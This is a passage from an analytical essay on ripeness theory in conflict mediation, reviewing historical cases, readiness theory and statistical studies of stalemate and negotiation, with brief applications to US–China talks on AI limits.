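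In Kosovo, the threat of NATO bombing persuaded Milosevic to accept a ceasefire in autumn 1998. The mediators did not ask the ethnic Albanian rebels to sign it, and they kept fighting. At talks in Rambouillet, France, in February 1999, the United States demanded a referendum on Kosovo's independence after three years, and Milosevic's diplomats refused to discuss it. When NATO began bombing in March, Yugoslav forces killed about 10,000 ethnic Albanians within weeks and drove some 850,000 out of the province. After eleven weeks, Milosevic accepted a deal that did not include the referendum. Kuperman had warned in a newspaper article in October 1998 that bombing could provoke mass killing, so at least on this point he was not relying on hindsight.

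These failures count against Zartman's practical advice that mediators can ripen a conflict by raising its level until it hurts. They do not refute Zartman, because he never claimed that pressure always works and he described resistant reactions himself. It is hard to say how strongly the failures count against his advice, because mediators do not choose their conflicts at random. Greig (2013), writing about Syria, notes that mediation tends to be used in the most difficult conflicts, and coercion is probably used in the most difficult of those. Some of these attempts might have failed whatever the mediators did. Kuperman also supports his three conditions with the same three conflicts, so the conditions still need to be tested on others.

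Kuperman's conditions do not apply directly to McGuire's proposal to press China with chip controls, which involves no armies or enclaves, but the Bosnian Serbs' reasoning might. They attacked in July 1995 because outside pressure was shifting the balance against them and they expected to be weaker later. A government that expects to fall further behind could likewise act early instead of negotiating.

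### Stalemates that pass without a settlement

Collections of successful negotiations leave out cases like Syria. *The War for Syria* places the start of the stalemate between Bashar al-Assad's government and the opposition after 2012. Peace talks in Geneva failed in February 2014. In January 2015 the Carnegie Endowment (2015), an American think tank, observed that the previous year's large military and diplomatic changes had not broken the political deadlock. Lundgren, in *Mediation in Syria*, reviews mediation by the Arab League and the United Nations up to spring 2016 and finds only limited achievements, mainly temporary ceasefires.

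Russia entered the war on the government's side in September 2015 and changed the military balance. When Russia announced a partial withdrawal of its forces in March 2016, many people hoped a political process would follow. *Did Russian Intervention Break the Syrian Stalemate* (2016), published by the Middle East research group MERIP, predicted that the war would continue on a different course, and it did. In December 2024, twelve years after the stalemate set in, the rebels won by capturing Damascus, and Assad fled.

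Zartman's theory can explain why the Syrian parties did not settle in 2014, but it could have explained a settlement just as easily. Rival foreign patrons kept the parties supplied, so perhaps the deadlock never hurt their leaders enough, or perhaps they saw no way out. The first explanation is attractive because Cambodia's factions settled once they had reason to fear losing their patrons. But if the Syrian parties had signed a peace agreement in 2014, an analyst could have explained it by pointing to the casualties and failed offensives of the previous two years.

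Individual cases are still useful. El Salvador and Angola show how a failed escalation can change leaders' minds. The great powers' agreement on Cambodia and the Muslim side at Dayton may be counterexamples to the theory, though in both cases the evidence about what leaders felt is open to dispute.

Such cases cannot show how often hurting stalemates lead to talks. Suppose that historians study 20 wars in which serious talks began and find a hurting stalemate in 18 of them. If there were 24 hurting stalemates in the same period, talks followed three-quarters of them, and a forecaster who identifies a new one should expect talks. If there were 180, talks followed only one in ten, and she should not expect them. The 20 histories would be the same in both scenarios. To estimate how often talks follow, researchers need a list of stalemates compiled without regard to how each one ended, or a continuous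 record of a single conflict, including the months when nothing happened, such as scholars have attempted for Nagorno-Karabakh.

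## Statements, memoirs and interviews: can leaders' perceptions be observed?

Anyone who records a conflict month by month has to judge each time whether its leaders feel trapped, because Zartman's definition counts only their perception. Outsiders cannot see that perception and have to infer it from speeches, budgets, troop movements and, years later, memoirs. Zartman and de Soto write in their handbook that the perfect sign would be a statement by one party that it was stuck, that this hurt, and that it had therefore decided to look for another way. They concede that often nobody says anything like this, because the belief stays within a small circle or in one leader's mind.

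Leaders may not think in terms of ripeness. Cantekin (2016), in *Ripeness and Readiness Theories in International Conflict Resolution*, relays an objection from the mediator John Paul Lederach, who says that outsiders with time to reflect see a situation as ripe for peace, but people living from one emergency to the next rarely do. An observer will therefore learn more by asking whether leaders still think they can win, and whether they think the other side would make a deal, than by asking whether the moment is ripe.

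### Why leaders hide how much they hurt

Leaders also have reasons to mislead. The political scientist James Fearon, in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), asks why governments fight when a settlement would spare both sides the losses of war. Part of his answer is that each government knows things about its own strength and resolve that the other does not, and gains by misstating them. It may exaggerate its willingness to fight in order to win concessions. It may also hide its strength to protect a military advantage, or hide its willingness to fight so that it doesn't look like the aggressor.

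Fearon uses a simple model to show why talk alone does not solve this. One state decides how much to take from another, which then either accepts the loss or goes to war. The first state doesn't know how bad the second would find a war. Suppose the second can announce what it would fight for and loses nothing by doing so. If the first state took less after a tough announcement, the second would make one whether or not it meant it. The first state therefore learns nothing and makes the same demand whatever it hears, unless it chooses its demands at random.

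Rivals may ignore a leader's statements even when they are true. On 18 July 1914 the German secretary of state wrote that there was "certain to be some blustering in St. Petersburg." Three days later Russia's foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate Austrian threats or military measures against Serbia. The warning had little effect in Berlin, but Russia did go to war.

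Fearon was writing about resolve before a war, but his reasoning also applies to pain during one. A government that admits it cannot bear a conflict much longer invites its opponent to wait for better terms. Governments will therefore claim they can go on for as long as it takes, whether or not they are suffering. Conversely, a leader who still expects to win may claim to want peace, either to please a patron or to get a truce in which to rearm.

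A forecaster can express this as a likelihood ratio, which is how much more often a sign appears when a hypothesis is true than when it is false. Suppose that in a given year, 10 percent of leaders who feel trapped say so publicly, and 2 percent of leaders who don't feel trapped say that they do. The ratio is 5. A forecaster who began with a 30 percent chance that a leader feels trapped should raise it to 68 percent if he says so. If he doesn't, she should lower it only to 28 percent, because most trapped leaders keep quiet too. The figures are invented, but they show why an admission may change a forecast substantially while the lack of one barely changes it.

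An admission is most informative when making it would hurt someone who did not mean it. Fearon's examples of such signals include mobilising troops, signing alliances and making public commitments that voters would punish a leader for breaking. A leader who tells his own supporters that they cannot win takes a comparable risk, so his words deserve more weight than a private assurance to a foreign mediator. Republicans in Northern Ireland did this when they argued openly that they could not force a British withdrawal on their own. Fearon also cites work by the economists Joseph Farrell and Robert Gibbons in which even talk that carries no such risk can credibly signal a willingness to negotiate seriously.

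### Zartman and de Soto's checklist

Zartman and de Soto tell mediators to look for objective signs of stalemate and pain, such as failed attacks and rising costs, and for subjective ones in what people say and write. They add a shorter list of signs that the parties see a way out. An observer could record most of these before talks begin, but two observers would often disagree about what they meant:

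| Sign | Can an observer record it before talks begin? | Would two observers agree? |
|---|---|---|
| Failed escalation | Usually | On the attack, but less on whether it failed for good |
| Rising costs and losses | Yes, where figures are public | On the figures, but not on what is unbearable |
| Change of leader | Yes | On the change, but not on its meaning |
| Allies losing interest | Partly, since much of the pressure is private | On cuts in aid, but less on motives |
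| Official statements | Yes, if public | Often not |
| Press comment, protests, business opinion | Yes | Often not, since there is so much to choose from |
| Offers, ceasefires and contacts | Only the public ones | On the wording, but not on sincerity |

A failed escalation is the best of these signs because it has a date and leaders find it hard to ignore, but its effect may not last. Israel and Hamas escalated their conflict in Gaza in early 2008, found that neither could prevail, and turned to an informal ceasefire and secret negotiations. They repeated the cycle at a higher level of violence a year later. Zartman and de Soto also describe attacks meant to show strength and invite talks. In 1988 Iraqi forces repeatedly entered Iran, withdrew and called for negotiations. An observer could also have concluded that Iraq withdrew because it could not hold the ground it took, and would need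 Iraqi plans to tell which explanation was right.

Costs and casualties are easy to count, but a count does not show how much they hurt. Deaths among white soldiers in Angola in 1985–86 alarmed South Africa's ruling minority in a way that other deaths had not. Zartman and de Soto suggest comparing costs with the level a government considers acceptable, which it may have announced in advance or may suddenly "discover" as costs rise. An analyst who knows that talks followed can easily attribute such a limit to the government, whether or not it had one.

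The same kind of loss can push parties toward talks or toward fighting. The Indian Ocean tsunami helped open talks between Indonesia and the rebels in Aceh. A drought in the Horn of Africa in the mid-1970s sent refugees to Mogadishu, where they urged the Somali government to drive the Ethiopians out of the refugees' lands.

Changes of leader are just as ambiguous. Zartman and de Soto see a possible sign of ripeness when a moderate replaces a hard-liner. But they also note that it may take someone with strong nationalist credentials to make peace, as with the generals Charles de Gaulle in Algeria, Dwight Eisenhower in Korea and Yitzhak Rabin in Israel. If the arrival of either a moderate or a nationalist can be a sign of ripeness, the change alone should hardly change a forecast. An observer has to find out why the new leader won and what he has said about the conflict, as the handbook advises.

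The warring parties' allies may feel the pain of a war before the parties do. In 1979 the foreign supporters of both sides in Rhodesia tired of the war first and pressed them to accept mediation. In El Salvador large landowners had moved into urban business and no longer needed the war. Economic data could show this shift as it happened, but not whether the landowners had told the government to settle.

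Statements leave the most room for interpretation. Joe Slovo, the South African Communist leader, said that the government could no longer rule and his own side could not seize power, so both had to compromise. Few would dispute his meaning, but he said this when negotiations were already taking shape, so it could not have helped anyone forecast their start.

The handbook also quotes an American delegate to the talks on protecting the ozone layer, who warned in January 1985 that the margin between "complacency" and "catastrophe" was uncomfortably small. Zartman and de Soto insert "stalemate" after "complacency" and "hurt" after "catastrophe". But a complacent government does not feel stuck, and the catastrophe was a future danger rather than present pain. If two experts can read this warning as evidence of a hurting stalemate, other readers could find one in almost any worried speech, including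 those by American and Chinese officials about AI.

They also advise mediators to watch for slight changes in standard language, leaks and trial balloons. Official statements may contradict these hints, and the contradiction may indicate a debate inside the government. This is good advice for a mediator, who can follow up a hint in private, but a forecaster who counts both the hint and its denial as evidence of ripeness will find ripeness even where there is none.

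Signs of a way out depend on how the other side responds to them. Hamas was observing a ceasefire when it won the Palestinian elections of January 2006, and it then offered to share power with its rival Fatah. The United States, Russia, the European Union and the United Nations rebuffed it and set strict conditions for contact. Early contacts are also a poor guide to when talks will begin. South African business leaders started visiting the African National Congress (ANC) in exile in 1986, four years before talks began.

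The handbook has no rule for combining the signs. Zartman and de Soto say that more signs make a stronger case, that one may be enough, and that the absence of some need not cancel others. They were writing for mediators and did not need a scoring system, but a researcher does. She could ask several people to rate the same statements separately, with the dates and later events removed, and report how often they agreed. Without such a check, no one can tell whether she has identified the leaders' perceptions or her own expectations.

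### What mediators' memoirs can show

Memoirs may reveal what someone privately believed, but the ones Zartman relies on most come from mediators, who can testify directly only to their own beliefs. Mediators also disagree with one another. In June 1991, as Yugoslavia was breaking up, US Secretary of State James Baker visited Belgrade and told President Bush the same day that serious dialogue would not begin until the parties had "a greater sense of urgency and danger." Holbrooke, the mediator at Dayton, called Baker's assessment a crucial misreading.

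Holbrooke's account shows how far a mediator's view can differ from a leader's. By October 1995 he believed the fighting had reached an equilibrium, and he told President Izetbegovic that continuing the war would be "shooting craps with your nation's destiny." Izetbegovic probably did not yet feel stuck if Holbrooke had to argue the point so forcefully. Zartman concludes that alert practitioners have little difficulty recognising a hurting stalemate, though not all practitioners are alert. Unless he can identify the alert ones before the outcome is known, he can dismiss any mistaken judgement as a lack of alertness.

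### When pain hardens refusal

Even an observer who reads a government's pain correctly doesn't know what the government will do about it. In November 1979 Iranian militants seized the US embassy in Tehran, and Iran did not release the last hostages until January 1981. Zartman describes two explanations for the delay, and the established one is that Iran would not negotiate while holding the hostages was worth more to its leaders than releasing them, as it was until the 1980 parliamentary election.

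In the newer explanation, American pressure was the obstacle, because Iranian leaders wanted the United States to admit wrongdoing and the pressure showed that it had not admitted any. If so, the pressure delayed the talks, whereas in the established explanation it may have made little difference until the hostages lost their value. Zartman does not settle the question, though he suspects that the hostages' falling value explains President Carter's eventual success better than Carter's approach does.

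Pressure can also make a party resist by worsening its image of its opponent, which helps it justify further resistance. Zartman thinks observers can generally tell from people's language when they see their struggle as sacred. But some initial resistance is normal, so early defiance may come from a government that will negotiate within months or from one that will not negotiate for years.

Zartman suggests that contrition may open talks with such opponents when pain does not. The United States tried this with North Korea, which captured the American navy ship *Pueblo* in 1968 and released the crew after an American apology. He admits that people cite the episode more as an aberration than as a model. He ends by saying that even true believers "must eat too", so pain will work on them given enough time and patience. Because he sets no limit on the time, no refusal to negotiate could disprove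 this claim.

A forecaster therefore has to estimate both how much pain a party feels and how it responds to pain. Suppose that pain raises the chance of talks from 10 to 30 percent with one kind of government and lowers it from 10 to 5 percent with another. If she thinks the two kinds are equally likely, she should forecast 17.5 percent, even if she is certain that the government is in pain. The same uncertainty applies to McGuire's plan to press China with chip controls, because either kind of government might make defiant statements.

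### Readiness theory

The social psychologist Dean Pruitt tried to make these perceptions easier to study. His *Prenegotiation Development of Optimism in Intractable Conflict* (2015) presents readiness theory as mainly a restatement of ripeness theory. He rates each party separately and by degree on its motivation to end the conflict and its optimism that negotiation would produce an agreement.

A party's motivation rises when it is failing to win, and more when it is losing. It also rises when the costs or risks are intolerable. In Cantekin's summary of the theory, optimism grows when a party lowers its aims, when it comes to believe the other side also wants a way out, and when an acceptable agreement begins to take shape.

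Pruitt combines the two by multiplication:

readiness = motivation × optimism

He does not attach units to motivation or optimism, but scoring each from 0 to 1 and multiplying them illustrates how they combine. A desperate party with little hope might score 0.9 for motivation and 0.2 for optimism, giving a readiness of 0.18. A less desperate party with more hope might score 0.3 and 0.6, giving the same readiness. Each component can make up for weakness in the other, but if either is zero, so is readiness.

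Because motivation and optimism are multiplied, optimism also has more effect on a party that badly wants the conflict to end. Raising optimism from 0.2 to 0.4 adds 0.18 to readiness if motivation is 0.9, but only 0.02 if motivation is 0.1. By this reasoning, an American AI pause that persuaded Beijing a deal was possible would achieve little if Beijing didn't much want one.

Pruitt warns that a party with no motivation to end a conflict may take the other side's conciliatory behaviour for weakness and fight more vigorously. The formula does not capture this danger, because under it more optimism never reduces readiness. Pruitt allows another exception when powerful outsiders push for a settlement, since they can force parties into negotiations that the parties expect to fail. Parties need less readiness for exploratory contacts than for formal negotiations.

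Readiness theory also takes account of divisions within each side. Each contains hawks, moderates and doves, and Pruitt measures the ripeness of a conflict by the breadth of the "central coalition", the people and factions on both sides who are ready to negotiate. The better organised or armed the extremists are, the broader the coalition must be to absorb or neutralise them. This helps with cases like Northern Ireland, where the unionists' power to block a deal mattered as much as their opinion of it. But an observer has to work out what several factions think, instead of two leaders.

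*The Hurting Way Out* (Görzig and Hofmann 2016) argues that the two elements of ripeness constrain each other. If one side makes a generous offer, the factions on the other side will not all reach a hurting stalemate at the same time. Such an offer may therefore split the party that receives it, and an analyst has to decide which faction's perception counts.

Rating each party by degree lets a researcher record gradual change, see which party is holding back, and tell whether that party lacks a reason to settle or lacks hope of settling. Pruitt also argues that his version fits more historical cases than Zartman's. It probably does, but a theory that replaces strict requirements with adjustable quantities will usually fit more cases, whether or not it is closer to the truth.

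Zartman objects to Pruitt's concept of readiness, much as he does to Kleiboer's "willingness", because it starts with what ripeness theory is supposed to explain. But an analyst can measure motivation separately, using evidence of defeats, costs and outside pressure.

Few other scholars have tested readiness theory, and their results are mixed. Cantekin reports that Amira Schiff used it to identify more influences on the Aceh peace process than other theories could, but found it complex. Kevin Frank studied the border dispute between Djibouti and Eritrea, which Qatar brought to mediation in 2010, and struggled to find either motivation or optimism on Eritrea's side.

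Readiness theory also does not solve the problem of secrecy. Pruitt studied the Israeli–Palestinian talks in Oslo, the end of apartheid and the Northern Ireland settlement, and in all three the main source of optimism was a secret channel. Israeli academics met Palestinian officials five times over about four months before Israel sent diplomats. White South African academics met ANC officers in England for three years, and the head of the white delegation told his wife that he would trust his ANC counterpart with his life. In Northern Ireland, messages passed through two intermediaries over about nine years.

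When a reporter exposed a second channel between British intelligence and Sinn Féin in Northern Ireland, leaders on both sides stopped using it and quickly issued statements excusing themselves. Anyone relying on public statements would have missed the growing optimism and might have concluded there was none. Pruitt accepts that his theory, like Zartman's, explains past peace processes better than it predicts future ones.

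### Interviews and experiments

Interviews could in principle reveal beliefs that leaders keep out of their speeches. Pruitt relied mostly on books and articles for his three cases and used only three interviews, all about Northern Ireland. All three cases also ended in negotiated agreements, so they have the same bias as other collections of successes.

Coleman, Hacking and colleagues (2008), in *Reconstructing ripeness I*, interviewed scholar-practitioners, experts who both study long conflicts and work in them, about how to get opponents to engage constructively. They drew themes from the interviews instead of testing hypotheses set in advance. They regarded ripeness theory as a useful start with limited power to explain intractable conflicts, and proposed rethinking it using dynamical systems theory, which studies how interacting parts change over time. But their interviewees were people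 who try to influence the parties to a conflict, so the study provides expert opinion about what moves leaders, not a direct record of what leaders felt.

An earlier experiment, reported in *Fostering Ripeness in Seemingly Intractable Conflict* (Coleman, 2000), came closer to a test. It compared four strategies for making disputants more committed to peace. Each strategy either pushed for change or removed obstacles to it, and dealt with either the process or the outcome. Removing obstacles in the process worked better than pushing for an outcome. This is a modest reason to doubt that more pressure is the best way to ripen a conflict. But Coleman defined ripeness as a party's commitment to de-escalate, which is closer to what Zartman wants to explain than to the hurting stalemate he uses to explain it.

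Pruitt also cites his own experiment from 1967, in which pairs of students repeatedly played a prisoner's dilemma for money. If both cooperated, each gained 12 units, and if neither did, each gained 6. If only one cooperated, he gained nothing and the other gained 18. The students saw the game in one of two forms, which describe what each choice gives to the player and to the partner:

| Choice | Form A: self, partner | Form B: self, partner |
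|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 0, 12 | 6, 6 |
| Do not cooperate | 6, 0 | 12, −6 |

The two forms produce identical totals when both players' choices are added together. But in form A a player seems to need his partner's help to gain much, while in form B he seems to do best by harming his partner. The students overwhelmingly cooperated in form A and refused to in form B.

This supports the general idea behind both theories that people respond to how they perceive a situation, even when the payoffs are the same. It does not test ripeness, because the students were not stuck in a worsening conflict and did not have to decide whether to open talks. None of these experiments tests Zartman's theory directly. To do that, an experimenter would have to randomly vary whether two sides were deadlocked and how much the deadlock harmed them, then record which pairs asked to negotiate.

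## Statistical tests of stalemate and negotiation

Unlike most histories of peace agreements, statistical studies include the months in which nobody negotiated, so they can show whether talks are more common when a conflict is deadlocked and painful than when it is not. Researchers need a countable substitute for leaders' perceptions, such as clashes or deaths. Zartman could reject any such substitute, because he holds that only perceptions make a stalemate. Schrodt and colleagues disagree, and consider objective signs a reasonable basis for testing ripeness as long as nobody expects them to determine the outcome.

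### Measuring ripeness from news reports

Schrodt and colleagues used a computer program to turn Reuters and Agence France-Presse reports on four conflict areas into monthly counts of events. The program sorted conflict and cooperation into words and physical acts, and counted negotiations separately. For each area, they then correlated negotiation in a given month with conflict up to 20 months earlier and up to 20 months later. If a hurting stalemate leads to talks, and talks relieve it, negotiation should correlate positively with earlier conflict and negatively with conflict some time later.

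The first tests used the level of conflict in the Israeli–Palestinian record, measured in six ways, such as the total over six months or the worst month of the six. All six measures correlated strongly with later negotiation, but the correlations were also high for conflict after the negotiations. Violent periods were also periods of frequent talks, and the talks did not seem to reduce the violence.

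A measure of change did better. They added up all conflict events over six months and subtracted the total for the six-month period ending eight months earlier. If the latest total was 300 events and the earlier one 200, the measure was +100, which meant that the conflict had escalated. On this measure the expected pattern appeared in three of the four areas, though the timing varied:

| Conflict area | Months of data | When escalation was most strongly associated with talks | When conflict declined |
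|---|---|---|---|
| Israel–Lebanon | 284 | At the time of the talks | 8–12 months after |
| Former Yugoslavia | 154 | At about the time of the talks | 8–12 months after |
| Israel–Palestine | 236 | 12–14 months before | 12–16 months after |
| Liberia and Sierra Leone | 157 | After the talks | 8–12 months after |

In West Africa, negotiations tended to come before a rise in conflict, the reverse of what ripeness theory implies. Schrodt and colleagues note that an earlier study with different data also found that international intervention there increased conflict in the short term.

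They then ran the same test on cooperation, which should have grown as violence fell if talks were resolving these conflicts. Instead, cooperation dropped after negotiations in all four areas, and in every area except Israel–Palestine the change in cooperation followed nearly the same curve as the change in conflict. They suspect this is because journalists lose interest in a country when the killing subsides, so acts of cooperation may continue unreported. Israel–Palestine, which news agencies covered most steadily, also showed the clearest difference between conflict and cooperation in the months before talks.

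The method of calculating change may also have produced part of the pattern. If reports of every kind peak around the time of talks and then return to normal, the measure eight months later compares a normal period with the peak, so it turns negative even if the talks achieved nothing. That would explain a decline about eight months after negotiations, and why conflict and cooperation moved together.

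The measure also probably doesn't capture a stalemate. Zartman describes a stalemate as a plateau, whereas a high score here means that fighting has recently increased. Such an increase better fits his idea of a catastrophe, or the failed offensives in El Salvador and Angola. But an offensive that is succeeding could produce the same counts as one that failed.

Schrodt and colleagues call their results "a mixed success". They chose the eight-month interval partly because the journalist Robert Kaplan had said at a talk that diplomacy takes about eight months to work. A ten-month interval gave stronger correlations, and they tried nothing longer. They also did most of their exploring on the Israeli–Palestinian data, which they later thought was possibly a mistake because that conflict turned out to be unlike the others.

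### How long a conflict has lasted

Mooradian and Druckman (1999) compared mediation before and after the worst fighting in the war between Armenians and Azerbaijanis over Nagorno-Karabakh. According to Schrodt and colleagues, they found that mediation became effective only after eleven months of high-casualty fighting that began in 1993. Zartman would expect this order of events, but the war had only one period of such heavy fighting, so anything else that changed in those months could also explain why mediation began to work.

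One alternative explanation is the passage of time. Regan and Stam (2000) are among the scholars who study how many months or years into a dispute mediation is most likely to help. Ripeness depends instead on how much the conflict hurts the parties, and a conflict can stay bearable for decades or become unbearable within a year.

Greig and Diehl (2005), in *The Peacekeeping-Peacemaking Dilemma*, provide evidence on both ideas. They studied 48 enduring rivalries between 1946 and 1996 and 150 civil wars between 1946 and 1999. An enduring rivalry is a pair of states with at least six militarised disputes over twenty years or more. For every month of each conflict, they recorded whether mediation or direct negotiation took place.

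Talks became less likely as the months passed, both between rivals and between civil war parties. In civil wars, late mediation was more likely to succeed, while late negotiation without a mediator was less likely to succeed. DeRouen, Bercovitch and Pospieszna found in *Introducing the Civil Wars Mediation (CWM) dataset*, which covers 319 episodes of civil war, that longer wars were more likely to have had mediation. This is compatible with the decline in talks over time, because a longer war has more months in which someone might try to mediate, so the chance of mediation over the whole war can rise even as the chance in any one month falls. A forecaster with a two-year deadline needs the monthly chance.

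Casualties had a similarly mixed effect. In the civil wars Greig and Diehl studied, those with higher average casualties had fewer talks. They also multiplied casualties by the length of the war and treated the result as a sign of a hurting stalemate. Wars that scored higher on this measure had more mediation and more negotiation. This gives Zartman some support, since he expects pain to matter when it continues with no end in sight, but a high score doesn't show that either side was stuck. DeRouen and colleagues found only a weak link between battle deaths and mediation.

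### Deadlock among rival states and rebels

Studies that measure deadlock itself have produced less consistent results. Greig's *Moments of Opportunity* (2001) examined mediation between enduring rivals. According to a later summary by Greig and Diehl, mediation was most likely to succeed when a pair's earlier disputes had been more severe and more of them had ended in stalemate. Greig also found that the conditions for short-term success differed significantly from those for lasting improvement in the relationship. Forecasters should therefore not assume that whatever predicts a quick agreement also predicts whether a treaty will last.

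The result on stalemate did not hold in the 2005 study, in which Greig and Diehl ran two versions of their model for rival states. When they graded outcomes as failure, partial settlement or full settlement, a larger share of stalemates was associated with fewer mediation attempts and less success. When they counted only full settlements as success, stalemate no longer had a clear effect on mediation attempts or on the success of mediation, though it was still associated with fewer successful negotiations. More severe past disputes were associated with fewer mediation attempts in one version and more in the other. An effect that changes direction depending on how outcomes are coded should have little influence on a forecast.

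The second version also suggests that rivalries involving a major power have less mediation but more direct negotiation than other rivalries. That would fit the United States and China, which have no obvious mediator, but the first version shows no such difference.

Records of who won individual battles in civil wars allow a closer look at deadlock. Walter's count of military stalemates treated each war as a whole, so it could not show whether talks became more likely in the months when fighting was deadlocked. *Battle Stalemates and Rebel Negotiation Attempts in Civil Wars* uses monthly data on 63 pairs of governments and rebel groups that fought in Africa between 1997 and 2010. Rebels proposed negotiations sooner when they had fought a run of drawn battles. The start of formal talks, however, was linked only to rebel victories, not to drawn battles.

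This is awkward for a theory in which both sides must feel stuck. After a draw, rebels may see that they can resist the state but not defeat it, which gives them a reason to ask for terms. The government seems to accept only when it is losing ground. Zartman has a reasonable answer, because he describes stalemates as forming when the stronger side weakens and the weaker side gains strength. A rebel victory could therefore convince a government that it cannot win. But it could equally convince the rebels that they can win, and battle results alone do not show which belief was more common.

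Clayton (2013), in *Let's Talk About Peace*, found that mediation and settlement were more likely when the rebels' strength was closer to the government's. Oil made both less likely because it strengthened the government relative to the rebels. These results fit the idea that a side with a clear advantage has little reason to talk. *Rebels at the Gates*, an analysis of 46 African civil conflicts, found that where battles took place, how quickly they moved and how widely they spread all affected diplomacy, so a mediator may find an opening without waiting for a deadlock.

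### Why some stalemates never lead to a settlement

Many wars last for decades without either side winning or settling. In *Why Do Some Civil Wars Last So Much Longer than Others?*, Fearon (2004) studied 128 civil wars that began after 1945. A quarter lasted two years or less, and another quarter lasted at least twelve. About 2.3 wars began each year and about 1.85 ended, so unfinished wars accumulated. By 1999 the average war in progress had lasted almost 16 years.

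Fearon's data suggest that wars with more deaths a year are shorter, but this effect disappeared once he took account of the kind of war. Before that adjustment, expected duration fell from 15.1 years for wars with about 500 deaths a year to 8.2 years for those with about 39,000. Much of the difference came from what he calls "sons of the soil" wars, in which an ethnic minority on a country's periphery fights migrants whom the state supports. He estimates that half of such wars last longer than 24 years, compared with about 8 years for wars with none of the special features he identified. They are usually small, and Fearon thinks the government may not find them worth ending. This is consistent with Zartman's theory, since such a deadlock hurts the government too little to push it to negotiate.

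Other long wars are very destructive, and Zartman's theory has more difficulty explaining them. If both sides are suffering and neither can win, they should be able to find a compromise that leaves both better off. Fearon's earlier explanation, that each side hides its true strength, works for the first years of a war, but it is hard to believe that two armies still misjudge each other that badly after fifteen years of fighting.

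Fearon's answer is a commitment problem, which arises when two sides would both prefer a deal to fighting but one of them cannot credibly promise to keep it. In his model, an economic crisis or political collapse weakens the government, and rebels in one region take the opportunity to fight. The government would now give the region autonomy in exchange for peace. But the rebels expect the government to regain its strength, and then nothing will stop it from taking the autonomy back.

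An example with invented numbers shows how this can block a deal. In peacetime the region is worth 100 a year. War destroys 40 of that and leaves each side with 30, while an even split would give each side 50. But the government is strong in four years out of five, and in those years it can keep everything. Even if it handed over the whole region in its weak years, the rebels would average only 20 a year. They do better by fighting on for 30, even though both sides understand the situation perfectly and would prefer the even split.

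Zartman could say that these parties lack a way out, but his definition does not require either side to be able to bind itself. The government in this example may be sincere and still be unable to bind itself for the years when it will be strong again. The two sides could meet the definition, open serious talks and still fail to agree. Fearon's explanation therefore applies mainly to whether talks end in agreement.

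Pressure does not solve a commitment problem and may create one. If Beijing accepted limits on AI because American chip controls had left it temporarily behind, Washington would have to ask what would make Beijing keep to those limits once it caught up. Beijing would have a similar worry about Washington, the stronger side.

### Do peacekeepers reduce the incentive to negotiate?

Peacekeepers offer a way to test what happens when someone relieves the pain of a conflict without resolving it. Optimists think a period of calm builds trust and lets leaders negotiate without looking weak. Zartman's theory suggests that a ceasefire removes the losses and urgency that lead parties to negotiate. People have the same disagreement about an AI pause.

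Greig and Diehl found fewer talks between rival states when UN peacekeepers were present. Their estimates imply that peacekeepers lowered the chance of mediation in an average month from about 1.5 percent to between 0.4 and 0.7 percent, and the chance of direct negotiation from about 1.8 percent to between 0.8 and 1.1 percent, depending on the version of the model. When the rivals negotiated directly, peacekeepers reduced the likelihood of a full settlement more than any other factor in the model.

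Civil wars did not show the same pattern. Peacekeepers had no reliable effect on whether talks succeeded, and their presence was associated with somewhat fewer direct negotiations but more mediation. In one version of the analysis, the monthly chance of mediation rose from about 3.4 to 5.3 percent when peacekeepers were present. If easing the pain of war always discouraged diplomacy, mediation should have declined in civil wars too.

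Conflicts that receive peacekeepers also differ from those that do not. The UN tends to send peacekeepers to severe conflicts, where talks may be less likely to succeed anyway. They usually arrive after a ceasefire, which often follows a burst of diplomacy, so the number of talks might have fallen afterwards even without them. Greig and Diehl controlled for the severity of past disputes and compared periods with and without peacekeepers in the same conflicts. They also corrected for how mediators choose which conflicts to enter, but did not apply the same correction to the UN's choice of where to send troops. The result for rival states is based on only 11 operations in 10 rivalries, so a few frozen disputes such as Cyprus could strongly influence it.

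Greig and Diehl consider another reason, besides relief from pain, why peacekeepers might reduce negotiation. Fighting shows each side how strong the other is, and a ceasefire may interrupt this before they have learned enough to agree on terms. If so, peacekeepers should do more harm to direct negotiation than to mediation, because a mediator can supply some of the missing information. Greig and Diehl's results on full settlements between rivals fit that prediction.

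Greig and Diehl also found that talks were even less common when peacekeepers were present but failed to stop the fighting. If a lack of pain discouraged talks, renewed fighting should have led the parties to resume them. Greig and Diehl had not expected this result and say that none of the theories they tested explains it. Perhaps the failure persuaded everyone involved that diplomacy was hopeless, which in Zartman's terms would mean that they no longer saw a way out.

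### Fitting the past and forecasting the future

Nearly all of these studies describe conflicts whose outcomes the researchers already knew. A model can fit the outcomes used to build it and still fail to forecast new ones, so researchers can show that it can forecast only if it also correctly predicts outcomes they did not use.

The distinction matters because anyone who tries enough indicators will find some that fit by luck. If a researcher tests 20 independent, worthless indicators, each with a 5 percent chance of looking significant, the chance that at least one will is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64 percent. On Israel–Palestine alone, Schrodt and colleagues looked at six measures of the level of conflict and five of its change, each at 41 monthly positions. Neighbouring months resemble each other, so these 451 combinations amount to far fewer independent attempts, but still enough that some could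 easily fit by chance.

Fearon sorted the wars he studied by length, looked for patterns and then built a theory to explain them. He writes that he should have set aside a third or half of the wars at random and checked the patterns against those. *The Role of Theory in Conflict Prediction* (Mittermaier 2026) describes a similar check for forecasters, who build a model without the most recent data, perhaps the last available year, and then test its predictions against that year.

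DeRouen and colleagues report that their models do "a good job" of predicting which civil wars had mediation, but they tested the models on the same wars they had used to build them. They do compare the models with always guessing "no mediation", which would have been right 71 percent of the time because mediation occurred in 92 of the 319 episodes. A more serious problem for forecasting is that one of their main predictors is the total length of the war, which nobody knows until the war ends.

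Ruhe (2015), in *Anticipating mediated talks*, tried to predict mediation from the recent course of the fighting, using data on low-intensity African conflicts from 1993 to 2004. His theory is close to Zartman's. He expects intense fighting to make mediation more likely only if neither side has a good chance of winning, because a side that expects to win also expects its opponent to suffer the damage. The data supported this prediction, which is better evidence for the combination of pain and deadlock than a simple count of casualties would be.

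In Political Violence at a Glance's *What Are the Prospects of Preventive Diplomacy?* (2015), Ruhe reports that early in a conflict, more intense fighting near the national capital was associated with a higher chance of mediated talks, while more intense fighting far from the capital was associated with a lower one. An observer could record the intensity and location of the fighting as it happened, without knowing what any leader thought.

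Ruhe reports that his model predicts the start of mediation "with high accuracy". How useful that is depends on how accuracy is measured, because mediation is rare in any given month. It took place in 436 of the 12,648 months in Greig and Diehl's data on civil wars. Someone who predicted "no mediation" every month would be right 97 percent of the time but would never identify an opportunity to mediate.

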